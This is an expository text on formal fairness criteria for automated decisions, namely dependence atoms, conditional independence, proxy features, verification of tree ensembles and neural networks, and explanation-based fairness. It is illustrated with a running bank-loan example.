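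Judging one decision can even be harder than judging a whole classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues point this out for universal fairness, which requires every explanation of a decision to be free of protected features. Two inputs are enough to show that a classifier violates this requirement, but showing that a single decision violates it means finding an explanation that includes a protected feature and proving that no smaller part of that explanation would be sufficient.

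### Boosted trees

Boosted trees are a common type of model for tabular data such as loan applications. Each tree tests a few of the applicant's features and outputs a number, and the sum of these numbers determines the decision. The formula for an SMT solver therefore needs only the tests, the numbers and their sum.

In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues ran 110 tests of this kind on a laptop. They trained ten models on each of four datasets that are common in fairness research, and tested each model separately for every protected feature. The models had 50 trees per class, each at most three splits deep. The average time per test ranged from 0.36 to 87 seconds, depending on the dataset. The slowest test took almost 18 minutes, on a dataset whose 21 features were encoded as 1,073 yes-or-no columns. All but two of the tests found a violating pair.

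This result is only limited evidence against the models, because a single violating pair anywhere in the feature space makes a model fail. The training method also had access to the protected features, and nothing discouraged their use. The formula contains no constraints, so some of the pairs may include people who cannot exist, such as someone recorded under two races. Still, by the rule about added features, a model that fails unawareness on the feature space also fails every atom that permits only some of the same features.

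Solvers can now handle much larger models. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, wrote the search as constraints on weighted sums of yes-or-no variables. Varshney and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, which solves linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. Their method works for models with up to 800 trees of depth 8. It can also search for violating pairs that resemble the people in the training data, so the pairs it finds are less likely to include an impossible person.

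A single pair does not show how widespread the problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore count violations. Each tree compares a numerical feature with only a few thresholds, so the trees together divide the feature space into a finite number of regions, and everyone in a region gets the same score. Their tool estimates the number of regions in which changing protected features could move the score by more than a chosen margin. The estimate has a guaranteed error bound and confidence level. They tested the tool on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. This test is weaker than the atom because a score change within the margin can still turn an approval into a refusal.

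### Programs and neural networks

An auditor can sometimes check an ordinary program without a solver. Teuber and Beckert used Joana, a tool that traces which values in a Java program can influence which others, to show that religion does not affect German wage tax. The program reuses many intermediate variables, so they wanted to rule out a programming error. They could not test every combination of inputs because 21 of the 35 inputs can be any integer. The fully automated proof covers all possible inputs, so the atom that permits every input except religion holds for wage tax on the whole feature space.

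Tools that trace influence can rule it out when there is no route from one value to another, but a route does not prove influence. In Cooper and Bousdira's bonus example, there is a route from sex to the bonus, although sex makes no difference for any real employee. In a fully connected neural network, there is almost always a route from every input to the output, because each input feeds into every neuron of the first layer. A verifier therefore has to work with the network's actual numerical values, which is much harder. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general-purpose software verifiers solved only a single-digit percentage of the benchmarks that contained whole networks.

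Specialised tools do better, but mostly on small networks. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares its tool, HyFair, with the earlier Fairify on 20 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. Both tools use two copies of the network that share all unprotected inputs, and search for protected values that make the outputs differ. Fairify gives this problem to an SMT solver. HyFair turns it into linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is active, and looks for the largest difference between the outputs. HyFair found more violations than Fairify in 17 of the 20 networks.

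A pass from these tools should be interpreted with some care. Akash and colleagues treat two of the networks as certified because HyFair found no violation in them, but their results also list violations that Fairify found in both. If the two tools tested the same property, at least one of them is wrong.

Neither tool tests exactly what the atom requires, because both count a violation only if the two scores differ by more than 0.05. Suppose a bank approves scores of at least 0.5. A man with a score of 0.51 and an otherwise identical woman with 0.48 would get different decisions, but the network would pass. If their scores were 0.80 and 0.90, the network would fail, although both applicants would get the loan.

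Another approach is concolic testing, which runs the network on real inputs and uses a solver to find changes that would lead to a different result. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) reports that Fairify found violations in 19 networks with a limit of 30 minutes per network. Concolic testing found violations in more networks but missed one that Fairify caught. Like any test on chosen inputs, it cannot prove that a network has no violations.

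One can also certify a network person by person. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, checked whether changing only the sensitive feature could alter each person's prediction in a sample of census data. For networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons, their tool certified 89 and 87 per cent of the sample respectively, in under a second per person. Each certificate covers only one person and that person's counterparts, so even if everyone in the sample had passed, somebody outside it could still get a different decision because of sex.

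*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes how to train networks that are provably fair over the whole input space, so no separate check is necessary. A simpler way to satisfy the dependence atom is to give a deterministic network only the permitted features. The atom then holds on the feature space whatever the network has learned. Verification is useful when a model also receives other inputs, such as religion in the wage-tax program.

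Auditors can check much larger networks if they accept a fairness score instead of a proof that there are no violating pairs. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a bank prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. The system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters. The proof establishes only that the network has a certain fairness score, and a network with a good score may still have violating pairs.

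As of September 2026, Tumlin and colleagues' method did not yet support attention, a mechanism that large language models rely on. Auditors instead test language models by querying them, as they do with models whose owners keep the workings secret.

### Paired queries

A paired query runs the model twice, first on a person's features and then on the same features with some of the non-permitted ones changed. If the decisions differ, the two inputs are a violating pair on the feature space. If the model is randomized, both runs need the same seed.

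The auditor can also use paired queries to find which feature made the difference, which the records could not show for applicants 3 and 4. Suppose the auditor resubmits applicant 4's data with only the postcode changed to N, and the bank's classifier still refuses. If the auditor instead changes only her sex to male, the classifier approves, so sex is responsible. This last query describes a man living in the women's hostel, so the violating pair exists only in the feature space.

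*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) automated this method in a tool called Themis. It draws an input at random, with every combination of values equally likely, and tries alternative values for the chosen features until one changes the decision or none are left. The "causal discrimination score" is the share of inputs for which the decision changes. If income and arrears are permitted, the bank's score is 25 per cent, because changing sex changes the decision for the four of the 16 combinations that have a high income and arrears. On the feature space, the score is zero exactly when the atom holds.

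Trying all the alternatives is slow when many features are not permitted. A faster method is to redraw the values of those features once at random and compare the classifier's decisions before and after. Theoretical computer scientists use this method to test whether a function depends only on a given set of variables. The chance of finding a difference is related to how far the classifier is from satisfying the atom.

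Let p be the share of inputs in a cell that the classifier approves. To give everyone in the cell the same decision, the bank would have to change a share min(p, 1 − p) of its decisions there. Two random inputs from the cell get different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p). Since the larger of p and 1 − p is at least one half,

min(p, 1 − p) ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ 2 min(p, 1 − p).

The same inequalities hold when we average over all cells. The chance that one paired query finds a violation is therefore at least the share of decisions the bank would have to change, and at most twice that share. The bank would have to change two of its 16 decisions, or one eighth. A random paired query lands in the cell with high income and arrears a quarter of the time, and redrawing then changes the sex half the time, so the chance of finding a violation is also one eighth.

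Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 decision programs, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of these was a decision tree trained on census data to avoid discriminating by gender. Its approval rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender altered the decision for 11.27 per cent of inputs. The tree favoured men for some inputs and women for others, and these differences mostly cancelled out in the approval rates. Changing race altered 38.4 per cent of its decisions, and changing one or more of gender, race and marital status altered 77.2 per cent.

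The score can only stay the same or rise as more features are allowed to change. This is the numerical form of the rule about added features, since each feature allowed to change is one fewer on the permitted list. When Themis searches for all sets of features that affect more than a given share of decisions, it can therefore skip every larger set that contains one it has already found. This reduced the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average.

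The percentages describe inputs drawn uniformly from the feature space, so 38.4 per cent of inputs may not correspond to 38.4 per cent of the people in the census. Many random inputs combine ages, jobs and family circumstances that rarely or never occur together. Galhotra and colleagues also define a score for a more realistic set of inputs, such as a bank's own customers. A loan company would probably care more about that score, but it is less informative about how the model would treat new kinds of applicant.

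A score of zero in a sample does not prove that the atom holds. Themis keeps drawing inputs until its margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), is small enough. Here p is the share of inputs so far whose decision changed, r is the number of inputs drawn, and z depends on the desired confidence. If no decision has changed, p and the calculated margin are both zero, so Themis stops as soon as it reaches its minimum number of inputs. A model that discriminates on one input in 10,000 could easily pass.

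## Conditional independence and equal approval rates

The decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested approved men and women at almost the same rate, yet changing gender altered about one decision in nine. Most practical fairness tools still compare rates between groups. Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, observe that three criteria based on statistical independence dominate these tools. The simplest requires equal approval rates between groups. Conditional independence refines it by comparing groups only among people with the same permitted features, which brings it close to the dependence atom.

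Write Pr(D = d | S = g) for the share of people with protected value g who get decision d. Equal approval rates, also known as demographic parity, means that

Each decision d has the same probability for any two protected values g and g′: Pr(D = d | S = g) = Pr(D = d | S = g′).

The bank's table fails this test, since two of the four men got the loan but only one of the four women did.

The decision is conditionally independent of the protected feature, given the permitted ones, if the same equation holds inside every cell:

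Pr(D = d | S = g, A = a) = Pr(D = d | S = g′, A = a) for every d, every cell a, and any g and g′ that occur in it.

Three of the bank's four cells pass. The fourth, high income with arrears, fails because the bank approves all of the men and none of the women. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, explain the role of A using the example of a woman at a consulting firm who says that the firm treats her worse than men in her position. By choosing that comparison, she implicitly accepts that the firm may treat people in other positions differently.

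### From the atom to conditional independence

If =(A; D) holds, everyone in a cell gets the same decision. All groups in that cell therefore have the same approval rate, either 0 or 100 per cent, so the atom implies conditional independence.

This proof works for any S, so if the atom holds, the decision is conditionally independent of sex, of postcode and of features that the bank never recorded. Conversely, if the decision is conditionally independent of every possible division into groups, the atom holds. If a cell contained both approvals and refusals, one could put the approved applicants in one group and the refused applicants in another, and their approval rates would be 100 and 0 per cent. Derr and Williamson make the same point for the case without permitted features, where only constant predictions are independent of every possible group.

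Independence from sex alone is a much weaker condition. If the bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant, men and women in every cell have the same chance of a loan, but two people in the same cell will often get different decisions. The same can happen without randomness. A bank that lends only to people born on even dates also treats the sexes alike, assuming that birthdays do not differ by sex, though an applicant born on the third could call the rule arbitrary.

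In a small cell, women's and men's approval rates rarely match exactly. With three women and two men, the women's rate can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the men's can be 0, 1/2 or 1. The two are equal only if nobody gets the loan or everybody does, and in both cases the atom also holds in that cell. A cell with w women and m men has gcd(w, m) + 1 possible common rates, so in a cell with four women and two men the rates could also match at 1/2. When gcd(w, m) is 1, exact conditional independence on the records and the atom are equivalent in that cell.

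Tossing a coin for each of the five people gives them all the same result only one time in 16. An auditor who insisted on exactly equal rates would therefore reject a fair lottery 15 times out of 16. For this reason, conditional independence is usually a condition on the process behind the decisions. Derr and Williamson, following the mathematician Richard von Mises, define independence through frequencies in an infinite sequence of people, which idealises observable finite sequences. Records provide only evidence about whether independence holds, and auditors assess that evidence with statistical tests.

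### Why approval rates can still differ

Suppose that income is the only permitted feature, that 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have a high income, and that the bank approves exactly the high earners. The atom holds, but the bank approves 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Whenever conditional independence holds, a group's approval rate is

Pr(D = yes | S = g) = Σ Pr(D = yes | A = a) × Pr(A = a | S = g),

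where the sum runs over all cells a. The first factor is the same for every group. Any gap in approval rates therefore comes from the second factor, which describes how the group is spread over the cells.

The same population under five lending rules shows how the three conditions come apart. The percentages for rules with coin tosses are expected values.

| Lending rule | Men approved | Women approved | Atom | Conditional independence | Equal rates |
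|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all high earners | 60% | 30% | yes | yes | no |
| Toss a coin for each high earner, refuse the rest | 30% | 15% | no | yes | no |
| Toss a coin for everyone | 50% | 50% | no | yes | yes |
| Approve high-earning women, toss a coin for each high-earning man, refuse the rest | 30% | 30% | no | no | yes |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | yes | yes | yes |

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. As Ritov and colleagues recount, the university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. When adjusted for department, the data showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates.

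Equal overall approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez et al., 2019) describes a college where department A admits 80 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants, while department B does the reverse. If four fifths of the women apply to A and four fifths of the men apply to B, the college admits 32 per cent of each sex.

### When equal rates follow

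Teuber and Beckert prove (Lemma 1) that noninterference implies equal approval rates if the protected input is statistically independent of the unprotected inputs. A group's approval rate is the average of the classifier's decisions over the group's unprotected inputs. Independence means that every group has the same distribution of these inputs, and noninterference means that the same unprotected inputs get the same decision in every group, so the averages are equal.

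The formula for approval rates yields a slightly stronger result. If the permitted features are independent of the protected one, Pr(A = a | S = g) is the same for every group, and so is the whole sum. Conditional independence is then enough for equal approval rates, even if the decision varies within cells. If equally many men and women had high incomes, the first two rules in the table would also give equal rates. Teuber and Beckert describe their assumption as strong, perhaps too strong, for fairness analysis.

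The converse of the lemma is false. In the paper's example, applicants ask for a loan of 1 to 10 units, with every amount equally common in both sexes. The program grants only loans of 1 to 5 units to one sex and only loans of 6 to 10 units to the other. Half of each sex gets a loan, but a man and a woman who ask for the same amount always get opposite decisions.

To detect such cases, Teuber and Beckert define fairness spread. For each combination of unprotected values, it takes the largest difference in approval probability between any two groups, then averages these differences over the population. In the loan example, the spread is 1, its maximum, even though the gap in approval rates is 0 because the differences cancel.

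### A mistaken lemma about equal rates within classes

Teuber and Beckert also wanted to allow justified exceptions, such as a lender that requires a higher credit score from borrowers near retirement. They use a function R that assigns every combination of a protected value g and unprotected values u to a class. A program P satisfies "restricted information flow" if

R(g, u) = R(g′, u) implies P(g, u) = P(g′, u) for all g, g′ and u.

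In their Lemma 2 they stated that, when protected and unprotected inputs are independent, this condition guarantees equal approval rates within each class. They have since withdrawn the lemma in a corrigendum, because Marco Favier found a counterexample. In the bank's terms, with savings as the only unprotected feature and all four combinations equally common, it looks like this:

| Sex | Savings | Class | Decision |
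|---|---|---|---|
| m | yes | 0 | yes |
| f | no | 0 | no |
| m | no | 1 | yes |
| f | yes | 1 | no |

In class 0 the program approves people with savings, and in class 1 it approves people without them. As a result, it approves every man and refuses every woman. Yet it satisfies restricted information flow, which compares a man and a woman only if they have the same savings and class. The condition holds only because no such pair exists.

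The dependence atom =(class; decision) requires the same decision for everyone in a class. The two people in class 0 form a violating pair, as do the two in class 1, so the program does not satisfy the atom. When the atom holds, the decision is constant within each class, so approval rates there are equal even if the inputs are not independent.

Restricted information flow is the dependence atom =(class, savings; decision) on the feature space. It is weaker than =(class; decision) by the rule about added features. It guarantees equal approval rates among people who share both class and savings, but the lemma was supposed to establish equal rates among everyone in the same class. The proof doesn't account for how sorting people into classes changes the joint distribution of sex and savings. The two are independent in the whole population, but in class 0 every man has savings and no woman does.

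The paper's retirement example has the same problem. Suppose credit scores from 1 to 10 are equally common at every age, and the lender requires a score of at least 6 from borrowers under 60 and at least 8 from older ones. Older borrowers with a score of 6 or 7 form one class, and everyone else forms a second, larger class. In the larger class, the lender approves half of the younger borrowers, those with scores from 6 to 10, but only three out of eight older borrowers (37.5 per cent), because the older borrowers in this class have scores of 1 to 5 or 8 to 10. Lemma 1 and the results on fairness spread do not depend on the withdrawn lemma.

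An incomplete list of permitted features can have a similar effect. Salimi and colleagues describe a second college, where both departments admit all qualified applicants and nobody else, and half the applicants of each sex are qualified. More of the qualified women apply to department A, so A admits 80 per cent of women and all the men, while B admits 20 per cent of women and 44.4 per cent of men. Given department alone, admission depends on sex, although neither department considers it. The atom =(department; admission) also fails. If qualification is added to the permitted features, both conditional independence and the dependence atom hold.

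### Independence atoms and weighted tables

Logicians also have an independence atom, D ⊥_A S. A table satisfies it if, for any two rows in the same cell, the cell also has a row with the decision of one and the protected value of the other (Hannula and Kontinen, 2018, *A finite axiomatization of conditional independence and inclusion dependencies*). Applicants 3 and 4 break this rule, since their cell contains neither a woman who got the loan nor a man who did not.

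The dependence atom is the special case D ⊥_A D. For any two applicants with the same values of A, it requires a row that contains both of their decisions, which is possible only if the decisions are the same.

In database theory, the independence atom corresponds to a multivalued dependency. To check it, we split the bank's table into one table with permitted features and decisions and another with permitted features and sex, then rejoin them by combining every pair of rows that agree on the permitted features. The dependency holds if this gives back exactly the original combinations. For the cell of applicants 3 and 4, rejoining produces four combinations instead of the original two. If the table has further columns that the dependency leaves out, the dependency is called "embedded".

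Like the definition of independence that Ascari and colleagues use, the independence atom ignores frequencies, so it holds in a cell where 99 of 100 men but only one of 100 women got the loan. Durand, Hannula and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic team semantics*, solve this by giving every row a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If several people have identical data, their shared row gets a correspondingly larger weight. The probabilistic independence atom requires, for every cell a, decision d and protected value g, that

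w(a, d) × w(a, g) = w(a, d, g) × w(a),

where w is the total weight of the rows with the given values. This is conditional independence written without division. The equation also works with head counts. For women who got the loan in the cell of 200, the left side is 100 × 100 and the right side is 1 × 200, so the atom fails.

Barlag, Hannula and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Foundations of Team Semantics via Semirings*, show that the two kinds of independence share one formula. Reading multiplication as "and" and summation as "there exists" turns the equation for weights into the rule for plain tables. Conditional independence therefore implies the independence atom. If a cell contains a woman and somebody who got the loan, the left side of the equation is positive, so the right side must be too, which means some woman in that cell got the loan. The dependence atom is the strongest of the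 three conditions and the independence atom is the weakest.

### Repairing training data

Adding records can never repair a violated dependence atom, but it can restore independence. The bank's table would satisfy the independence atom, and even conditional independence, if we added a refused man and an approved woman to its mixed cell. Salimi and colleagues use this fact to change a classifier's training data.

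The Capuchin system takes a table of past outcomes and a list of permitted features, called admissible. It inserts and deletes rows until the outcome is conditionally independent of all other features, including the protected one, given the permitted ones. A classifier that predicts the repaired outcomes closely enough provably satisfies a causal condition under which the protected feature can influence decisions only through permitted features.

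In the bank's terms, their worked example has a cell where three of five men and both women got the loan. The repair deletes one man who got the loan and one who did not, and inserts a woman who did not. Two of three men and two of three women then have a loan. Deleting both women would also make the data independent, because a cell without women has no rates to compare, and it would take two changes instead of three. A repair that aims only for the fewest changes can therefore remove a minority from part of the data.

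To take frequencies into account, Capuchin numbers identical rows 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting again at 1 for each different kind of row. It then repairs the data to satisfy a multivalued dependency that includes the number. A number unique to each person, like the bank's applicant number, would reveal that person's sex, so no cell with both sexes could satisfy the dependency.

Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general. One method uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies every required condition and as many optional ones as it can. The required conditions express independence, and each optional condition keeps an existing row or leaves out a new one. Another method treats the counts in each cell as a grid of decisions against protected values. Decisions and protected values are independent exactly when all rows of the grid are multiples of one another, so the method looks for a nearby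 grid with that property.

Salimi and colleagues tested the system on about 48,000 census records, with high income as the outcome. They treated sex as protected and marital status as inadmissible, and permitted features such as age, education, occupation and working hours. A version that enforced approximate independence removed almost half of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by 1 per cent.

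Training only on permitted features is simpler and, for a deterministic classifier, guarantees the atom. Salimi and colleagues found that it gave less accurate predictions than repair. They attribute the difference to approximate enforcement, so some of repair's extra accuracy comes from dependence it left in place. Their classifiers still received sex and marital status as inputs, so two people in the same cell could get different predictions. If repair and learning were both perfect, the predicted chance of a good outcome would be the same for everyone in a cell, and a classifier that approves whenever that chance exceeds one half would give them all the same decision.

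### Choosing a condition

The dependence atom suits decisions that a fixed rule is supposed to settle, such as wage tax or eligibility for a benefit. The auditor can check the atom without knowing anyone's sex, which is useful when the bank has not recorded it.

Conditional independence is more suitable when a lottery or an official's judgement may legitimately affect decisions and the concern is a particular protected feature. A school with more qualified applicants than places may have to admit one applicant and reject another with the same qualifications, but it can still give equally qualified boys and girls the same chance. To test this, the auditor needs data on the protected feature and enough people with each combination of permitted and protected features to estimate approval rates.

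Both conditions depend on who chooses the permitted features. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that conditional parity gives a decision maker a way to game the system, and recommends that domain experts or legal officers choose the features. The same advice applies to the dependence atom.

The standard of equal approval rates does not require a list of permitted features. Ritov and colleagues consider it appropriate for places in public secondary schools, because every family should have the same chance of a place whatever its background. They reject it for cannabis charges in Washington State, where an African American adult was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour charge. That ratio alone cannot show whom the police targeted, since cannabis use might differ between the groups.

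Approval rates are also useful when the auditor distrusts the permitted features. If women earn less because employers underpay them, a bank that lends by income alone satisfies the atom and conditional independence, but its approval rates still reflect the difference in pay.

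## Permitted features that determine the protected one

A bank that lends to every man and to no woman can satisfy the dependence atom =(A; D) if the permitted features A determine sex S. Any two people with the same permitted features then have the same sex, so they get the same decision D. Formally, =(A; S) and =(S; D) are true, so =(A; D) is true by transitivity.

A set of features that determines the protected feature exactly is a full proxy for it. Postcode is a full proxy for sex among the eight applicants, because N is the postcode of a men's hostel and S is the postcode of a women's hostel. Suppose postcode is the only permitted feature, and the bank approves all four men and refuses all four women. Twelve pairs of applicants share a postcode, and both people in each pair get the same decision, so the atom is true. More applicants would not change this, because any two people who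 share a postcode also share a sex.

Permitting a full proxy has the same effect as permitting the protected feature itself. If =(A; S) is true of a table, then =(A; D) is true exactly when =(A, S; D) is. If =(A; D) is true, then =(A, S; D) is true by the rule about added features. Conversely, if =(A, S; D) is true, two people who agree on A also agree on S, so they get the same decision. This is why the bank's actual classifier passes once postcode is permitted.

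Conditional independence does not detect the problem either, since no cell contains both men and women to compare. Overall approval rates still differ between men and women.

### Reading sex or reading postcode

Suppose an auditor complains, and the bank replaces "male" with "lives in N" in its program. This changes no decision about anyone who can exist. The old and new programs give different results for only two of the 16 combinations in the feature space, both of which include a high income and arrears. One is a man in the women's hostel, whom only the old program approves, and the other is a woman in the men's hostel, whom only the new program approves.

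An auditor who cannot read the code can tell the programs apart only by testing them on these impossible applicants. The results matter partly because constraints change. If the men's hostel began to admit women, the old program would refuse a woman there with a high income and arrears but approve men there in the same position. The new program would approve them all.

The difference can also matter to applicants who want to know what to change. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide the credit for a model's output among features. The interventional version varies features independently, which creates impossible combinations, and credits only features that the model reads. The observational version respects the correlations in the data, so it can credit a feature that the model never reads. The researchers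 trained a model of default risk on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then let hypothetical applicants change up to ten features to the average values, starting with those that each version ranked as most important. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. By the same reasoning, a refused applicant would want to know whether the bank reads her sex or her postcode, since she can change her postcode more easily.

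However, a trained model's answers about impossible applicants may be accidental. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on inputs far from its training data as extrapolation. If sex and postcode always coincide in the records, a training algorithm can fit the records equally well with either one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) compares a function that ignores one of its features with an altered version that gives the same outputs on real data, so both have zero test error. On more than half of the data points, interventional Shapley values for the altered version rank the feature that the original ignores above the one that matters. A bank could similarly change its program's answers about impossible applicants to satisfy an auditor, without changing any real decision.

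The legality of using a proxy can depend on intent. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact, a way of identifying discriminatory lending from statistics, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The new official interpretation, quoted by the National Consumer Law Center, prohibits neutral criteria only when they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disfavouring people by protected characteristics. The rewritten program would probably break this rule if the bank chose postcode to keep refusing the same women, but perhaps not if a training algorithm happened to select it.

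*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that in EU law, using a proxy "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic may amount to direct discrimination, which generally has no defence of objective justification. On that view, both programs could be unlawful whatever the bank intended. In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen instead treat prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination as a third kind.

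### Features that determine sex only in combination

Removing postcode from the permitted list solves the bank's problem, because =(income, arrears; decision) is false for applicants 3 and 4. But sometimes no single feature causes the problem. Suppose a hostel has two buildings with two floors each, and houses equal numbers of people as follows.

| | East building | West building |
|---|---|---|
| Upper floor | women | men |
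| Ground floor | men | women |

Suppose a person's building and floor each give no clue to their sex, but together determine it. If both features are permitted, a bank that lends only to men satisfies the dependence atom. An auditor who tests the permitted features one at a time will find no proxy. Cooper and Bousdira give a similar abstract example in which the protected feature is the "exclusive or" of two unprotected features, meaning it is true when exactly one of them is true. Their classifier returns the protected feature, yet it satisfies unawareness under the constraints.

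The hostel also shows why it is hard to define "using sex" by inputs and outputs alone. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, consider four conditions on such a definition:

- A model uses the protected feature if it takes that feature as an input and changing the input can change the output.
- Replacing the protected feature with a formula that always predicts it does not end the use.
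- Adding or removing an input that has no effect makes no difference.
- A model does not use the protected feature if its inputs are statistically independent of it.

They prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy all four. For example, suppose a bank approves men on the ground floor and women on the upper floor. By the first condition, this rule uses sex. We can then replace sex with the formula that computes it from building and floor. The men on the ground floor and the women on the upper floor are exactly the people in the East building, so the rule becomes "approve everyone in the East building". By the second condition, it still uses sex. Floor no longer has any effect, so by the third condition we can remove it. But building alone is independent of sex, so by the fourth condition the rule does not use sex.

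Datta and colleagues therefore examine the text of the program. They say a program uses a proxy if an intermediate step computes one and its result can affect the output. By this definition, a program that first works out sex from building and floor uses a proxy, but one that makes the same decisions by checking only for the East building does not. The dependence atom cannot distinguish the two programs, which is a drawback only if fairness depends on how a program reaches its decisions.

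Their definition of a perfect proxy requires the proxy and the protected feature to determine each other. Otherwise almost any model with enough inputs would count as using a proxy, because its inputs taken together usually predict race or sex. For example, suppose a bank lends in two zip codes, one mostly white and one mostly black. An applicant's zip code may reveal race, but being in one of those two zip codes does not, so the bank does not use a proxy for race. Not every use of a proxy is wrongful, and the theory leaves that judgement to human experts.

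### Fair explanations under constraints

Cooper and Bousdira look for hidden dependence in the explanations of individual decisions. In one example, an employer considers two features for a bonus, sex and whether the employee has taken three months of parental leave, which only women can take. Suppose the employer gives the bonus only to men. A woman who took the leave cannot prove discrimination by pointing to a man who also took it and got the bonus, because no man can take it. The atom that permits only leave is still false, but each violating pair consists of a man and a woman, neither of whom took the leave.

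The remedy is to find the prime-implicant explanations of her decision, as follows.

1. Find every set of her feature values that guarantees the decision among all allowed combinations. "Took the leave" qualifies because everyone who took it is a woman, and "female" qualifies too.
2. Remove sets that contain an unnecessary value. This eliminates "female and took the leave".
3. For each remaining set, find its coverage, which is all the allowed combinations that contain those values. "Took the leave" covers only women who took it, whereas "female" covers all women.
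4. Discard a set if another one covers everything it covers and more. Only "female" is left, so the decision has no fair explanation.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) introduced the idea of comparing explanations' coverage to remove redundant ones. For instance, if a classifier approves all women, it is redundant to add that it approves a particular woman because she is pregnant.

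As in the unconstrained case, a decision is existentially fair if at least one of its explanations is free of protected features, and universally fair if all are. A classifier has either property if all its decisions do. In the example of the hostel with two buildings, where the bank lends only to men, a resident's building and floor together cover one quarter of the residents, while "male" or "female" covers half. The broader explanation is preferred, and it uses a protected feature, so the classifier is not existentially fair.

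Cooper and Bousdira also describe a company that lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. Mothers who take leave must take both kinds, and part-time fathers cannot take both. So among part-time employees who took leave, the company refuses every mother and approves every father. The rule never mentions sex, so if working hours and both kinds of leave are permitted features, the atom holds on the whole feature space. Even querying combinations of features that no employee can have would reveal no violation.

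The explanations do reveal the problem. A part-time mother's refusal follows from her working hours and the two kinds of leave, but "part-time and female" replaces that explanation because it covers more cases. The additional cases are part-time women whom the company would refuse anyway because they took no leave. It is therefore debatable whether the explanation with broader coverage is the reason the company refused her.

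Existential and universal fairness differ in an example about adoption. An agency records whether the child is the same race as each of the two prospective parents, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the last of these three features is protected. If any two of them are true, so is the third, which leaves five possible combinations.

| Child matches parent 1 | Child matches parent 2 | Parents match | Approve if both match the child | Approve if either matches the child |
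|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no | no |

Both rules satisfy the dependence atom when the two comparisons with the child are permitted features. But the "both" rule refuses every mixed-race couple. Each of its refusals has a fair explanation, such as "parent 2 does not match the child". Refusals of mixed-race couples also have an unfair explanation, "the parents do not match", and neither explanation covers all the cases of the other. The "both" rule is therefore existentially but not universally fair, while the "either" rule is universally fair.

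If postcode is permitted, whether the bank's classifier is existentially fair depends on how many postcodes the women's hostel has. With one postcode, applicant 4's refusal has two explanations, "arrears and female" and "arrears and postcode S". They cover the same two combinations, so neither eliminates the other, and the classifier is existentially fair. If the hostel had two postcodes, "arrears and female" would cover more combinations than arrears with either postcode, so the refusal would have no fair explanation, even though nobody's decision had changed. Universal fairness rejects the classifier in both cases. It also rejects the program that reads postcode instead of sex, because explanations depend only on the decisions for allowed combinations.

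### When the definitions agree

Cooper and Bousdira prove that unawareness under constraints, existential fairness and universal fairness are equivalent for a classifier if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. The main step is to show that unawareness implies universal fairness. Let T be any explanation of person x's decision, and let y be anyone who shares the unprotected values in T. Let z be a person with y's unprotected values and x's protected values. Such a person is possible because no constraint links the two kinds of feature. By unawareness, y and z get the same decision, and z gets the same decision as x because z has all the values in T. So y gets the same decision as x, which means the unprotected part of T is enough to guarantee the decision. Since explanations contain nothing unnecessary, T has no protected part. The proof fails in the bank's case because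 z may be a woman in the men's hostel, which the constraints rule out.

A weaker condition is enough to guarantee a fair explanation. Constraints are "loose" for a person unless their unprotected values determine one of their protected values, and that protected value also occurs in people with different unprotected values. If the constraints are loose for someone, and the classifier gives the same decision to everyone with the same unprotected values, that person's decision has a fair explanation. In the home-working example, the constraints are loose for a full-time man who took no leave, because a woman could have the same record, but not for a part-time mother who took both kinds of leave. An auditor can identify the loose cases before seeing any classifier, and then search for explanations only in the others.

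That search can be much harder than checking the atom. Cooper and Bousdira place the problems in the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies questions by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. The name of each class gives the number of layers as a subscript, attached to Σ if the first layer is "there is" or to Π if it is "for every".

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
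| Does the classifier satisfy unawareness under the constraints? | coNP-complete (coNP is Π₁) |
| Are the constraints loose? | in Π₂ |
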